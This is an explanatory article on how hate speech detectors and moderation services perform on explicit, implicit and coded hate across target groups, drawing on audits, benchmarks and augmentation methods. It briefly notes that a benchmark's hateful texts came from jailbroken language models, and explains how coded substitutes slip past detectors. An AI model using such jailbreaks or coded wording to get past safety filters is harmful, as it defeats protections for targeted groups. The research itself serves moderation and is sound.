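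GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its statements lack the insinuations that became common later. They are also isolated sentences, averaging about 90 characters, without the surrounding conversation that often makes a remark hateful. A newer model could write about current events and more groups, as Zhang and colleagues' set of 34 groups does, but people would need to check its statements for the same reasons.

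Researchers still use the collection. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which presents a method for making language models less toxic, uses 10,000 of the collection's statements to test whether a model can recognise toxicity. The two main human checks together covered only 9,752 statements, so the paper probably relies on at least some labels that no person confirmed. Developers also use the RoBERTa detector trained on ToxiGen to judge what new language models write, as in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), so a model will look safe if it produces a kind of hate that the detector misses.

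The same problem arises when another detector scores the text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) had GPT-2 continue ToxiGen prompts while a safety method steered it away from toxic words. They report that 98.5% of the continuations were safe, meaning that Perspective gave them a toxicity score below 0.5. But Perspective missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, so many of the "safe" continuations could contain the kind of hate that ToxiGen was built to expose.

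## Explicit and coded phrasing compared

Nearly all of ToxiGen's statements contain no swearwords, so a low score on them doesn't show how well the same detector would handle open hostility. Comparing the two requires a test with both explicit and implicit hate against the same groups.

### Open and indirect insults to the same seven groups

HateCheck has three tests of openly derogatory hate and one of implicit derogation. Each test contains 140 cases, 20 for each of HateCheck's seven target groups. The table gives the percentage of cases that each detector flagged as hateful in these four tests and two others.

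| Test | Example | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, Founta's tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion | "I hate [group]" | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Very negative description | "[Group] are disgusting" | 88.6 | 84.3 | 95.7 |
| Open dehumanisation | "[Group] are scum" | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 |
| Implicit derogation | "[Group] belong in a zoo" | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | – | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
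| Neutral mention (harmless) | "I live with two [group]" | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 |

Recall on implicit derogation was lower than the average for the three openly derogatory tests by 18 points for the detector trained on Davidson's tweets, 24 points for the one trained on Founta's and 13 points for Perspective. Perspective had the smallest drop in points, but the share of hate it missed rose about sixfold, from 2.4% to 15%.

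Indirect wording may not account for all of this. Every test covers the same groups, but the implicit sentences don't restate the explicit ones. In one, the speaker would rather die than date a member of the group, which is arguably milder than calling the whole group scum. Every example of implicit derogation that Röttger and colleagues give also names its target, so the test provides little evidence about hate speech with no identity term.

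The detector trained on Davidson's tweets flagged neutral mentions more often than implicit insults, so its recall on implicit hate is not evidence that it detected the hostility. Perspective flagged far fewer neutral mentions than implicit insults, so it did distinguish between them.

Slurs are explicit, but all three detectors did even worse on them, because open hostility helps a detector only if it can recognize the words.

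### What "implicit" means in the dataset counts

The two BERT detectors had few examples of hate without profanity to learn from. Hartvigsen and colleagues list the implicit share as 30.2% in Davidson's collection and 26.1% in Founta's. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) reports the same percentages for hateful tweets with no swearword. At those rates, the versions that Röttger and colleagues used would contain roughly 430 and 1,300 such tweets, divided among all the target groups.

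This count only checks for words on a list of profanities, so it would class "I hate [group]" as implicit, although HateCheck classes it as explicit. The implicit share also depends on the list. For Waseem and Hovy's collection of sexist and racist tweets, it is 82.4% with the profanity list and 55.6% with the broader lexicon of abusive words that Wiegand and colleagues used.

They then read 2,500 texts from five datasets that their lexicon had classed as implicit abuse. In 14.5% of these texts they found explicit abuse that the lexicon had missed. They couldn't assign another 23.9% to any type, often because the abusive meaning depended on a missing link or image. Dehumanising metaphors, euphemisms and rhetorical questions each averaged less than 2%. Jokes made up 40.8% of the sample from the Social Bias Inference Corpus but none of the sample from another dataset, so a detector can learn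 very different things from two datasets with the same share of implicit text.

### The Implicit Hate Corpus

ElSherief and colleagues built the Implicit Hate Corpus to supply the implicit hate speech that earlier collections lacked. They used a list of American hate groups kept by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organisation, to choose the most-followed Twitter accounts for each of eight ideologies. From 4.7 million tweets posted between 2015 and 2017, they selected those with words typical of each ideology. They then removed tweets that a classifier judged offensive or that contained a listed swearword or slur. This filter largely explains why 96.8% of the corpus's hateful tweets count as implicit.

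Three crowdworkers labelled each remaining tweet. The majority label was implicit hate for 4,909 tweets, explicit hate for 933 and no hate for about 13,300. Research assistants sorted the implicit tweets into six types: white grievance, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. The researchers later added more examples of the rarer types.

The next table shows both kinds of error on implicit hate. The rates for harmless tweets follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

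| Detector | Implicit hate missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 38.7% | About 35% |
| BERT trained on the corpus | 34.0% | About 15% |
| BERT with extra machine-translated paraphrases | 26.8% | About 20% |

Training on implicit hate helped, but adding paraphrases reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The version with paraphrases missed 36.3% of incitement, 29.6% of white grievance and 23.3% of stereotypes, but only 12.3% of inferiority claims, 9.3% of irony and 5.5% of threats. The researchers had added extra tweets only for the last three types, and had found some of them with an earlier BERT classifier. They warn that tweets found this way may be easier to classify, so the low miss rate for threats doesn't mean that veiled threats are generally easy to detect.

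ElSherief and colleagues found coded symbols in 15 of 100 missed tweets they examined. Other misses relied on an implied cause and effect, such as liking a man "and he's white". False alarms often contained identity terms such as "Jew" or "Black". Annotators recorded the target of each implicitly hateful tweet, but the detection results are broken down only by type of hate, so they don't show whether tweets about certain groups were missed more often.

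### Coded terms

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) lists 340 coded terms collected from research, journalism and community-written glossaries. Some, such as certain emojis, only signal that the speaker belongs to a movement. Others name a policy or value with a hidden implication, or replace a group's name.

The researchers asked GPT-3 what each term meant, using 12 different prompts, and counted how often the answer contained the hidden meaning.

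| Type of coded term | Number of terms | Hidden meaning found |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent person or institution standing for a group | 10 | 61.8% |
| Name of a policy | 41 | 51.9% |
| Group label based on a stereotype | 64 | 49.7% |
| Symbol, emoji or abbreviation | 35 | 33.1% |
| Indirect description based on a stereotype | 34 | 31.1% |
| Arbitrary word substituted for a group's name | 23 | 26.1% |

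Arbitrary substitutes are hard because nothing in the word hints at the group, and people often choose them to avoid moderation. The prompt also made a large difference. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of answers when the prompt neither defined coded language nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3% when it did both. Such a hint is rarely available in moderation, because the coded word in a post hasn't been identified in advance.

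Mendelsohn and colleagues tested the detector Perspective on 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, filling each slot with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a coded term. The terms referred to three targets (Black people and other people of colour, Jews, and trans people), giving 7,665 sentences in total. For each target, Perspective gave sentences with coded terms lower average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity. Sentences with slurs also had lower average toxicity scores than those with ordinary group names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic, which agrees with the HateCheck results.

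This experiment isolates the choice of term better than a comparison of different posts, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. But the low scores aren't all clear errors. If the coded term is an ordinary word for people in finance, a sentence expressing hatred of them is not hate speech when read literally. A typical reader, whose reaction Perspective is designed to predict, might not know the code. The templates are also openly hostile, so the experiment tests whether a detector recognises the target, but not whether it recognises hidden hostility.

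Teaching a detector to flag the terms would also make it flag harmless posts. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the harmless meaning may be more common and that some terms come from the targeted group's own speech. Suppose 1,000 posts contain a coded term and 50 use it hatefully. A detector that flags the term catches all 50 but also flags 950 harmless posts. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) therefore uses language models to separate coded from ordinary uses of a term, and presents a large collection of coded examples for training.

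### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Models newer than GPT-3 still miss much more implicit than explicit hate. *ParsHate* (2026) is a Persian dataset in which 7% of the hateful posts are implicit. Fine-tuned versions of the open models LLaMA-3 and Gemma-3 both averaged an F1 of 84 on its explicit hate, but scored only 3 and 6 on implicit hate. LLaMA-3 labelled the post harmless in 83% of its errors on implicit hate, and in another 12% it labelled the post hateful but chose the wrong target.

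Implicit posts made up 31% of the hateful posts that the LLaMA model missed and 22% of those that GPT-5 missed. If the test posts had the same 7% share of implicit hate as the full dataset, LLaMA was about six times as likely to miss an implicit post as an explicit one, and GPT-5 nearly four times. But GPT-5 also flagged more harmless posts that used figurative language. The fine-tuned models may have failed partly because they had few implicit examples to train on, but the comparison doesn't separate this from the difficulty of the posts.

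For English, *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) tested several ways of prompting a language model to detect implicit hate against six groups. With these prompts, the model detected between 42% and 59% of the hate. A system in which a moderator model received input from other models representing the targeted communities detected 75% on average. Without that input, the moderator did particularly badly on hate against LGBTQ people and women. The remaining errors often involved stereotypes that require social or political knowledge to recognize.

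*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tries to supply such knowledge by having a language model write background information about each post, and tests this approach on the Implicit Hate Corpus.

Tests of how well recent models detect coded hate are harder to find. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) examines coded language in Chinese customer reviews, which are mostly about bad food, not hatred. Even with a definition and examples in the prompt, no model did best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision. Hate speech detection probably involves a similar trade-off, but wrongly removing a post about someone's religion does more harm than wrongly flagging a restaurant review.

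### When a group gap is really a phrasing gap

Suppose a detector catches 90% of explicit hate and 50% of implicit hate, whichever group is targeted. It will miss a larger share of the hate against groups that people attack more indirectly, so it can seem biased against those groups when its real weakness is implicit wording.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hate that is explicit | 80% | 30% |
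| Share of hate that is implicit | 20% | 70% |
| Overall recall | 82% | 62% |

The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of phrasing, so recall would be equal if both groups received the same mix. Group B is still less protected in practice, but adding openly hateful examples about it to the training data would help little.

Little is known about how the mix of explicit and coded hate differs between real groups. The glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues has more than 70 coded terms each for racism, antisemitism and transphobia, 16 for Islamophobia and one for misogyny. These are counts of documented terms, not of how often people use them. Counting posts with a word list can also mislead, because if the list has few slurs for a group, some explicit hate against that group will be classed as implicit.

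HateCheck's matched sentences differ only in the group they name. The detector trained on Davidson's tweets scored 39 points lower for women than for gay people on these sentences, so phrasing can't explain that gap. Perspective's scores varied by barely more than one point between groups, but implicit wording lowered its recall by 13 points. Any large gap between groups in Perspective's results on real posts would therefore more likely come from how people attack each group than from the group's name. Röttger and colleagues report scores by group and by test but not for each group on each test, so the results can't show whether implicit wording lowers recall more for some groups than for others.

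Wiegand and colleagues later held phrasing roughly constant in human-written text. They collected 2,221 English tweets in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women are the subject of a negative verb, and excluded any with an abusive word. The abusive tweets include accusations such as "[Group] terrorize the world daily", and the harmless ones include statements such as "[Group] grieve for Orlando". Because both kinds follow the same pattern, a detector can't separate them by spotting a slur, a group's name or a negative tone.

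| Detector | Abusive sentences missed | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 34.7% | 40.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus | 42.2% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on the Social Bias Inference Corpus | 9.6% | 73.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on DynaHate | 2.0% | 80.4% |
| Wiegand and colleagues' classifier | 24.0% | 32.2% |
| One human annotator | 14.6% | 22.2% |

The detector trained on DynaHate caught nearly all the abusive sentences, but it also flagged most of the non-abusive ones. On a test containing only abusive sentences, it would have scored far above the human annotator.

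Wiegand and colleagues' own classifier flags sentences that both describe a habit rather than a single event and present the group as wrongdoers or as holding views that most people reject. Its F1 was 70.6 for gay people, 71.4 for women, 71.8 for Jews and 72.5 for Muslims. These similar results suggest that such sentences are about equally hard to classify whichever of the four groups they describe. The scores don't show that ordinary detectors treat the groups equally, because this classifier applies the same rules to every group and the other detectors have no published scores by group. With only the wrongdoing clue, F1 ranged from 58.5 for Muslims to 67.6 for gay people, so a single clue can still work better for some groups than for others.

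Other evidence suggests that group differences persist among texts without open abuse. In ToxiGen, 93.9% to 99.8% of hateful statements contain no profanity, depending on the group targeted. The figure is 96.2% for Black people and 95.0% for Mexican people, so profanity can't explain why Gemini missed almost twice as much hate against Mexican people as against Black people, though differences in subtlety might.

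GPT-3's coverage of coded terms also varied by target. When Mendelsohn and colleagues prompted it for examples, it produced 80.3% of the racist terms used in formal or offline speech, 71.7% of the antisemitic ones and 44.8% of the transphobic ones. They suggest the transphobic figure is lower because many of the terms are recent, many are emojis, and the training data contained less text from transphobic communities. Emojis probably don't explain the gap in formal speech, so the other two reasons are more plausible there. GPT-3 produced fewer than 20% of the terms from informal online speech for every target, so those figures could not differ much between groups.

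To fully separate the effect of the target group from the effect of phrasing, a test would need explicit, implicit and coded versions of comparable hostility for each group, along with harmless sentences that use the same words. It would also need more than HateCheck's 20 implicit sentences per group. With 20 sentences, a recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, although using the same sentences for every group makes comparisons between groups more precise.

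## Audits of moderation services and language models

Researchers audit a finished system by sending it labelled texts and counting its errors. They need neither the developer's help nor the training data, so they can test the guard models and commercial services that websites use.

### A guard model's scores for 34 groups

HateBenchSet is a collection of 7,838 texts written by language models, about 230 for each of 34 groups. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write negative, neutral and positive texts about each group. Many of the requests contained a jailbreak, an instruction that gets around a model's safety training. Three of the researchers labelled the outputs and discarded refusals, which left 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts. Jailbroken models wrote 91% of the hateful texts. Shen and colleagues suspect that jailbroken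 models write more toxic sentences, so the collection is probably a better test of explicit than of implicit hate.

Zhang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, on the whole collection.

| Groups defined by | Texts | Hateful texts missed | Flags that were wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1,663 | 14.9% | 5.3% | 89.6 |
| Immigration or origin | 1,157 | 17.3% | 6.6% | 87.8 |
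| Disability | 1,167 | 18.8% | 10.6% | 85.1 |
| Gender | 1,362 | 22.7% | 7.6% | 84.2 |
| Race | 1,578 | 20.5% | 12.3% | 83.4 |
| Sexuality | 911 | 27.0% | 15.6% | 78.3 |
| All | 7,838 | 19.4% | 8.9% | 85.5 |

F1 scores for individual groups ranged from 92.8 for Christians to 63.5 for straight people. Scores were also low for men (73.8), Native Americans (79.1) and Asian people (80.2).

Texts about straight people seem to cause much of Llama Guard 3's low score for sexuality. The category covers gay, lesbian, bisexual and straight people, and its F1 is a weighted average of the scores for these groups. If straight people have a quarter of the weight, the other three groups average about 83, close to the score for race. Whether the model should flag hostility to straight people depends on the rule it is meant to enforce.

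F1 also favours categories in which more of the texts are hateful. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* generated a new version of the collection, in which the hateful share ranged from about 38% to 53% by group and was highest for religion. A detector that catches 80% of hate and flags 7% of harmless texts would have an F1 of about 84 at the lower share and 86 at the higher one. The hateful share therefore explains perhaps two points of the 11-point F1 gap between religion and sexuality. It does not affect the percentage of hate missed, which was 14.9% for religion and 27.0% for sexuality.

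Coverage alone doesn't explain the result for Christians. HateXplain has fewer than 100 posts about them, yet Llama Guard 3, Perspective and the language model GPT-5-mini all scored higher on Christians than on any other group in HateBenchSet. The texts about Christians may be easy to classify, or examples about other religions may have helped the systems classify them.

### Both kinds of error on the same texts

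Several audits used HateBenchSet, so their results can be roughly compared across systems. The rates for harmless texts below are calculated from the published precision and recall, except for GPT-5-mini, whose errors the researchers counted directly.

| System | Audit | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* | 8% | 18% |
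| OpenAI's older moderation model | Shen and colleagues | 10% | 19% |
| Perspective | Shen and colleagues | 13% | 22% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation model | *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* | 15% | 16% |
| BERT trained on HateXplain | Shen and colleagues | 19% | 30% |
| TweetHate, a detector trained on tweets | Shen and colleagues | 19% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Zhang and colleagues | 19% | 7% |

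Perspective's F1 score ranged from 66.7 for gay people to 93.3 for Christians. When Shen and colleagues also tested it on human-written comments from Measuring Hate Speech, the groups defined by sexuality ranked in a different order.

| Group | Perspective's F1, model-written texts | Perspective's F1, human-written comments |
|---|---|---|
| Straight people | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| Bisexual people | 75.1 | 84.7 |
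| Lesbians | 67.5 | 83.6 |
| Gay people | 66.7 | 80.4 |

Perspective appears to serve straight people best when audited only on the model-written texts, but worst when audited only on the comments. Llama Guard 3 scored 20 points lower than Perspective on the same model-written texts about straight people, so the ranking also depends on the system.

Over-flagging may explain Perspective's low scores for gay people and lesbians on model-written texts. Shen and colleagues replaced one word at a time in 1,000 texts to see which words changed a detector's score most. The most influential word for Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate was "gay". A detector that reacts this strongly to the word will flag some of the collection's friendly texts about gay people.

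*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* counted 87 correct and 508 false flags by Perspective on texts about gay people, but these counts are only weak evidence that Perspective over-flags such texts. The total of 595 flags is larger than the number of texts per group in either HateBenchSet (about 230) or the new version (about 320). The over-flagging also disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with the original study's results, so they attribute it to their own choice of thresholds.

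GPT-5-mini's F1 was lowest for Asian people (75.4), Black people (76.1) and non-binary people (77.1), compared with 95.9 for Christians. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and missed 299 hateful ones. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the three researchers who labelled the texts.

The model that wrote the test texts can affect results as much as the group the texts concern. Perspective's F1 was 87.8 on texts by GPT-3.5 and 62.1 on texts by GPT-4. Of GPT-4's harmless texts, 53% contained swearing, often for emphasis, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective wrongly flagged 54% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 19% of GPT-3.5's.

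### Disagreement between prompted models

*xList-Hate* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that prompted language models often disagree markedly about the same content. Zhang and colleagues' results for 14,385 posts from HateXplain, after removing those labelled "offensive", show the size of the disagreement. The rates for harmless posts can again be calculated from the published figures.

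| System | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 6% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11% | 26% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 24% | 22% |

The first three are general language models that answered the same yes-or-no question using the same definition of hate speech. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini missed similar amounts of hate, but GPT-4o-mini flagged far more harmless posts. Replacing one with the other would therefore change which posts a website allows, even if its rules stayed the same.

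These results are for whole datasets, and a model's score can vary more between datasets than between groups. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 89.0 on HateBenchSet and 65.8 on Measuring Hate Speech, and Llama Guard 3 had 85.5 and 56.2. To compute F1 on Measuring Hate Speech, researchers have to choose a cut-off for its severity scores, and that choice may account for some of the difference.

### Emerging targets and a definition without age

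Zhang and colleagues also tested 11 existing systems on New-Wave Hate, a benchmark covering six recent topics. The table lists F1 scores for seven of the systems.

| System | Anti-Asian hate | Russia–Ukraine war | Ageism | Vaccines | Masks | US Capitol riot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 81.5 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 39.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 77.7 | 49.5 | 58.7 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
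| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 82.8 | 74.0 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.9 | 71.6 | 40.8 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6 | 64.3 | 34.7 | 42.3 | 28.2 | 41.4 |
| RoBERTa trained on DynaHate | 75.0 | 71.8 | 40.0 | 51.2 | 57.1 | 54.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 65.9 | 67.6 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 12.4 | 24.3 |

All 11 systems scored highest on anti-Asian hate and the war, topics that involve race and nationality. The other topics involve age, opinions about vaccines and masks, or a political event, which many definitions of hate speech do not cover. The systems may therefore have missed texts on these topics because of the definitions of hate speech they apply, even if they detected the hostility.

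The prompt could have caused some of this. Zhang and colleagues had language models label their own dataset using a definition that lists race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin, but not age. If they used the same definition here, Claude Opus 4.6 could have labelled contempt for old people as harmless because it followed its instructions. On HateCheck, one language model missed more hate against immigrants when given a definition that did not list them. Running Claude on the same ageist texts with "age" added to the definition would measure the effect.

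The prompt can't explain every low score. OpenAI's service doesn't take a definition from the user, though the definition Shen and colleagues quote for it also omits age. The RoBERTa detector doesn't take a prompt either, and it scored 40.0 on ageism. A lack of examples about older people could be the cause, but the effects of the definition and the data are hard to separate, because researchers who leave a group out of their definition seldom collect examples about it. Zhang and colleagues left age out of their 34 groups because they consider hate speech against an age group hard to define.

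The exact scores also need caution. Zhang and colleagues write that Gemini caught only 3% of the ageist texts. A recall of 3% would limit F1 for hateful texts to less than 6 out of 100, but the published score is 34.7.

### Five commercial services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used two datasets with mostly implicit hate, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and two with mostly explicit hate, Civil Comments and HateXplain. In each cell, the first figure is the share of hateful texts missed and the second is the share of harmless texts flagged.

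| Service | ToxiGen (7,800 texts) | Social Bias Inference Corpus (33,000) | Civil Comments (50,000) | HateXplain (14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% |
| Google | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% / 6% | 53% / 9% | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% |
| Perspective | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% |

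The 33% miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the texts were hateful, so OpenAI's published accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54% of them. With that correction, only Google missed less than half of the hateful texts, and it also flagged 39% of the harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues report a "pinned" AUC for each of eight groups. They calculate it on a mix of texts, half about the group and half sampled at random from the whole dataset. This makes groups easier to compare, but the random half dilutes the differences between them. The table gives the results, in percent, for the three services that did best overall.

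| Group | Civil Comments: Amazon | Civil Comments: OpenAI | Civil Comments: Perspective | ToxiGen: Amazon | ToxiGen: OpenAI | ToxiGen: Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 92 | 80 | 91 | 80 | 86 | 85 |
| Black people | 86 | 73 | 87 | 68 | 87 | 75 |
| Disabled people | 96 | 83 | 95 | 80 | 93 | 82 |
| Women | 95 | 79 | 94 | 86 | 82 | 90 |
| Jewish people | 91 | 77 | 93 | 77 | 86 | 81 |
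| Latino people | 95 | 87 | 98 | 71 | 86 | 72 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 85 | 72 | 86 | 69 | 86 | 73 |
| Muslims | 89 | 74 | 89 | 75 | 85 | 86 |

Hartmann and colleagues write that the services handled texts about women most accurately, followed by texts about Black people. The scores support this only in part. On Civil Comments, the two lowest scores for all three services, and for Microsoft's, are on texts about Black and LGBTQ+ people. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's lowest score is on texts about women.

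The audit also found that the services tend to over-flag texts about Black and LGBTQ+ people, which fits the low scores for these two groups. Black people are a frequent target in hate-speech datasets, so many examples about a group evidently do not guarantee accurate moderation. The identity-term shortcut may be the reason.

Disabled people are rarely targets in the datasets, yet the AUC for this group was among the highest for these three services on Civil Comments. Hartmann and colleagues say that most services missed much of the hate against disabled people on ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. OpenAI's AUC of 93% on ToxiGen suggests that a lower threshold might catch more of that hate without new training examples.

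Google's service did much worse, with an AUC on ToxiGen of 41% for disabled people and 49% for Jewish people, no better than guessing. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Reporting only the share of hate caught would make the service look excellent for Jewish users.

### A representative day on Twitter

These test sets contain far more hate than a real platform does. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random samples of all tweets posted during the 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022. It includes 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them.

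On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Political, racial and gender groups were the most common targets. Political hate made up 66% of hateful tweets in German but did not occur in the Arabic sample. In India, 41% of hateful tweets were religious hate, mostly against Muslims. Hate based on disability, age or caste was so rare that Tonneau and colleagues put it under "other". Even a sample of this size is therefore too small to give a useful score for detecting hate against disabled or older people.

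The researchers measured detection with average precision. They calculated this by sorting the tweets by hatefulness score and averaging the precision at each hateful tweet in the list. The tested systems included Perspective, two small language models and the most downloaded open detectors for each language.

| Average precision | Existing datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over systems, languages and countries | 40.0% | 87.2% | 9.4% |
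| Perspective, English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| Perspective, French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Perspective, Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| Perspective, India | 61.9% | – | 42.9% |

The drop from 87.2% to 9.4% exaggerates how much worse the detectors became at telling hate from harmless text, because precision falls when hate is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful texts and flags 5% of harmless ones. On HateCheck, where 69% of cases are hateful, 97% of its flags would be correct, but on tweets of which 0.7% are hateful, only 10% would be. The distinction matters little to a platform, which has to deal with the false flags either way.

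Reviewers could check the flags by hand, but the workload would be heavy. If they read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English alone.

Many false alarms were tweets with insults or swearing but no protected target. On average, these made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. Other false alarms quoted or discussed hate speech.

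Detectors missed some kinds of hate more often than others. Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if its score was not in the top 1%. Political hate was overrepresented among the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender-based hate in seven. Religious hate was underrepresented in 10 and racial hate in eight. This partly matches the coverage of the datasets, in which politics is a less common target than race or religion. But gender is also a common target in the datasets, and a detector can miss political hate because it was not designed to flag it.

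Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether detection was related to coverage. They compared the share of datasets that name each target with the share of hateful tweets about that target. They took the dataset shares for each language from the review by Yu and colleagues, and classified the datasets for the four countries themselves. Detection was better where the two sets of shares matched more closely (r = 0.76, p = 0.003). It had no significant relation to the number of labelled examples (r = −0.47, p = 0.127).

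This is rare evidence from a real platform that the choice of targets matters more than the amount of data, but it consists of only 12 data points. The sample from Kenya has 31 hateful tweets and the one from India has 430. A higher share of hate raises average precision for any detector, and India has both the highest share of hate and the highest score, so the correlation can't separate this effect from that of coverage. Perspective did best in most of the samples, and nobody outside its developer knows whether its training data resemble the public datasets.

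### Thresholds, versions and secret training data

Two audits of the same service can produce very different error rates. On HateXplain, Hartmann and colleagues found that OpenAI's service missed 9% of hateful posts and flagged 41% of harmless ones, while Zhang and colleagues' results imply rates of 24% and 22%. Zhang and colleagues removed the "offensive" posts. Hartmann and colleagues probably included them, since their figures imply that about 59% of their posts counted as hateful. The audits may also have used different versions of the service or different combinations of its scores. The difference in error rates therefore doesn't show that the service became more lenient.

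The choice of threshold also changes results. Shen and colleagues report an F1 of 67.9 for Perspective on human-written comments from Measuring Hate Speech, while *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reports 48.4 on comments from the same source. The second figure uses the threshold that gave the highest F1 on HateBenchSet. Such a threshold makes a detector look better on the texts used to choose it and may work badly on others. A website without labelled posts of its own cannot find its best threshold.

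Services also change after an audit. OpenAI has retired the moderation model that Shen and colleagues tested. Its successor is available in dated versions, so a later audit can at least retest the same one. Perspective was still available for the 2026 rerun of HateBench, but the researchers could not tell whether its model had changed since the original study. That is a problem for the many studies that use Perspective's scores to measure toxicity, because two of them may have used different models under the same name.

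Developers disclose little about their moderation services. Of the five that Hartmann and colleagues audited, only one had published its model type and only one its model version. Because the training data is secret, auditors cannot rule out that a service was trained on the public test posts, which would inflate its scores, possibly for some groups more than others. Auditors also cannot count the examples about disabled people in Perspective's training data, and only its developer can add more and retrain it to see whether it misses less hate speech against them.

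## Adding generated examples for neglected groups to human-written data

If a detector's training data contain few posts about a group, the developer can use a program to generate more. This technique, called augmentation, costs far less than searching millions of posts for a rare kind of hate and paying people to label them. In experiments, it often raises scores for neglected groups, but much of the improvement seems to depend little on the new examples' content about those groups.

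### From counting examples to retraining

The developer first counts the hateful and harmless examples about each group. Suppose that 1,000 labelled posts include 12 about older people, four of them hateful. The developer then uses these 12 posts to create new ones. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) lists paraphrasing, back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) and prompting a language model to write new examples as methods. Simpler programs only change words in existing posts.

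| Method | What it could make of "[Group] are ruining this town" | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | "[Group] are wrecking this town" | In other sentences, deleting "not" reverses the meaning |
| Identity-term swapping | "[Another group] are ruining this town" | The claim may make no sense about the new group |
| Paraphrase | "This town has got worse because of [group]" | The hostility fades |
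| Generation | A new sentence blaming [group] for something else | The text is harmless or concerns the wrong group |

Each new text takes the label of the original post or the label that the developer requested. Because the text doesn't always fit its label, many developers add a filter. They train a classifier on the original posts, use it to label the new texts, and discard any text whose two labels differ. In *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2023) compared a filter that required only matching labels with one that also required a probability above 70%.

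The developer then adds the remaining texts to the original data, retrains the detector and tests it on each group separately. The test posts should be human-written, since a detector can learn a generator's style, as HateBERT probably did when trained on ToxiGen.

### Swapping one group's name for another

Given a list of group names, a program can swap the names in 200 hateful posts about one group to produce 1,200 posts about six others within seconds. If it does the same with harmless posts, the proportion of posts that are hateful is the same for every name, so a detector can no longer predict the label from the name. Swapping names is therefore a reasonable remedy for the identity-term shortcut.

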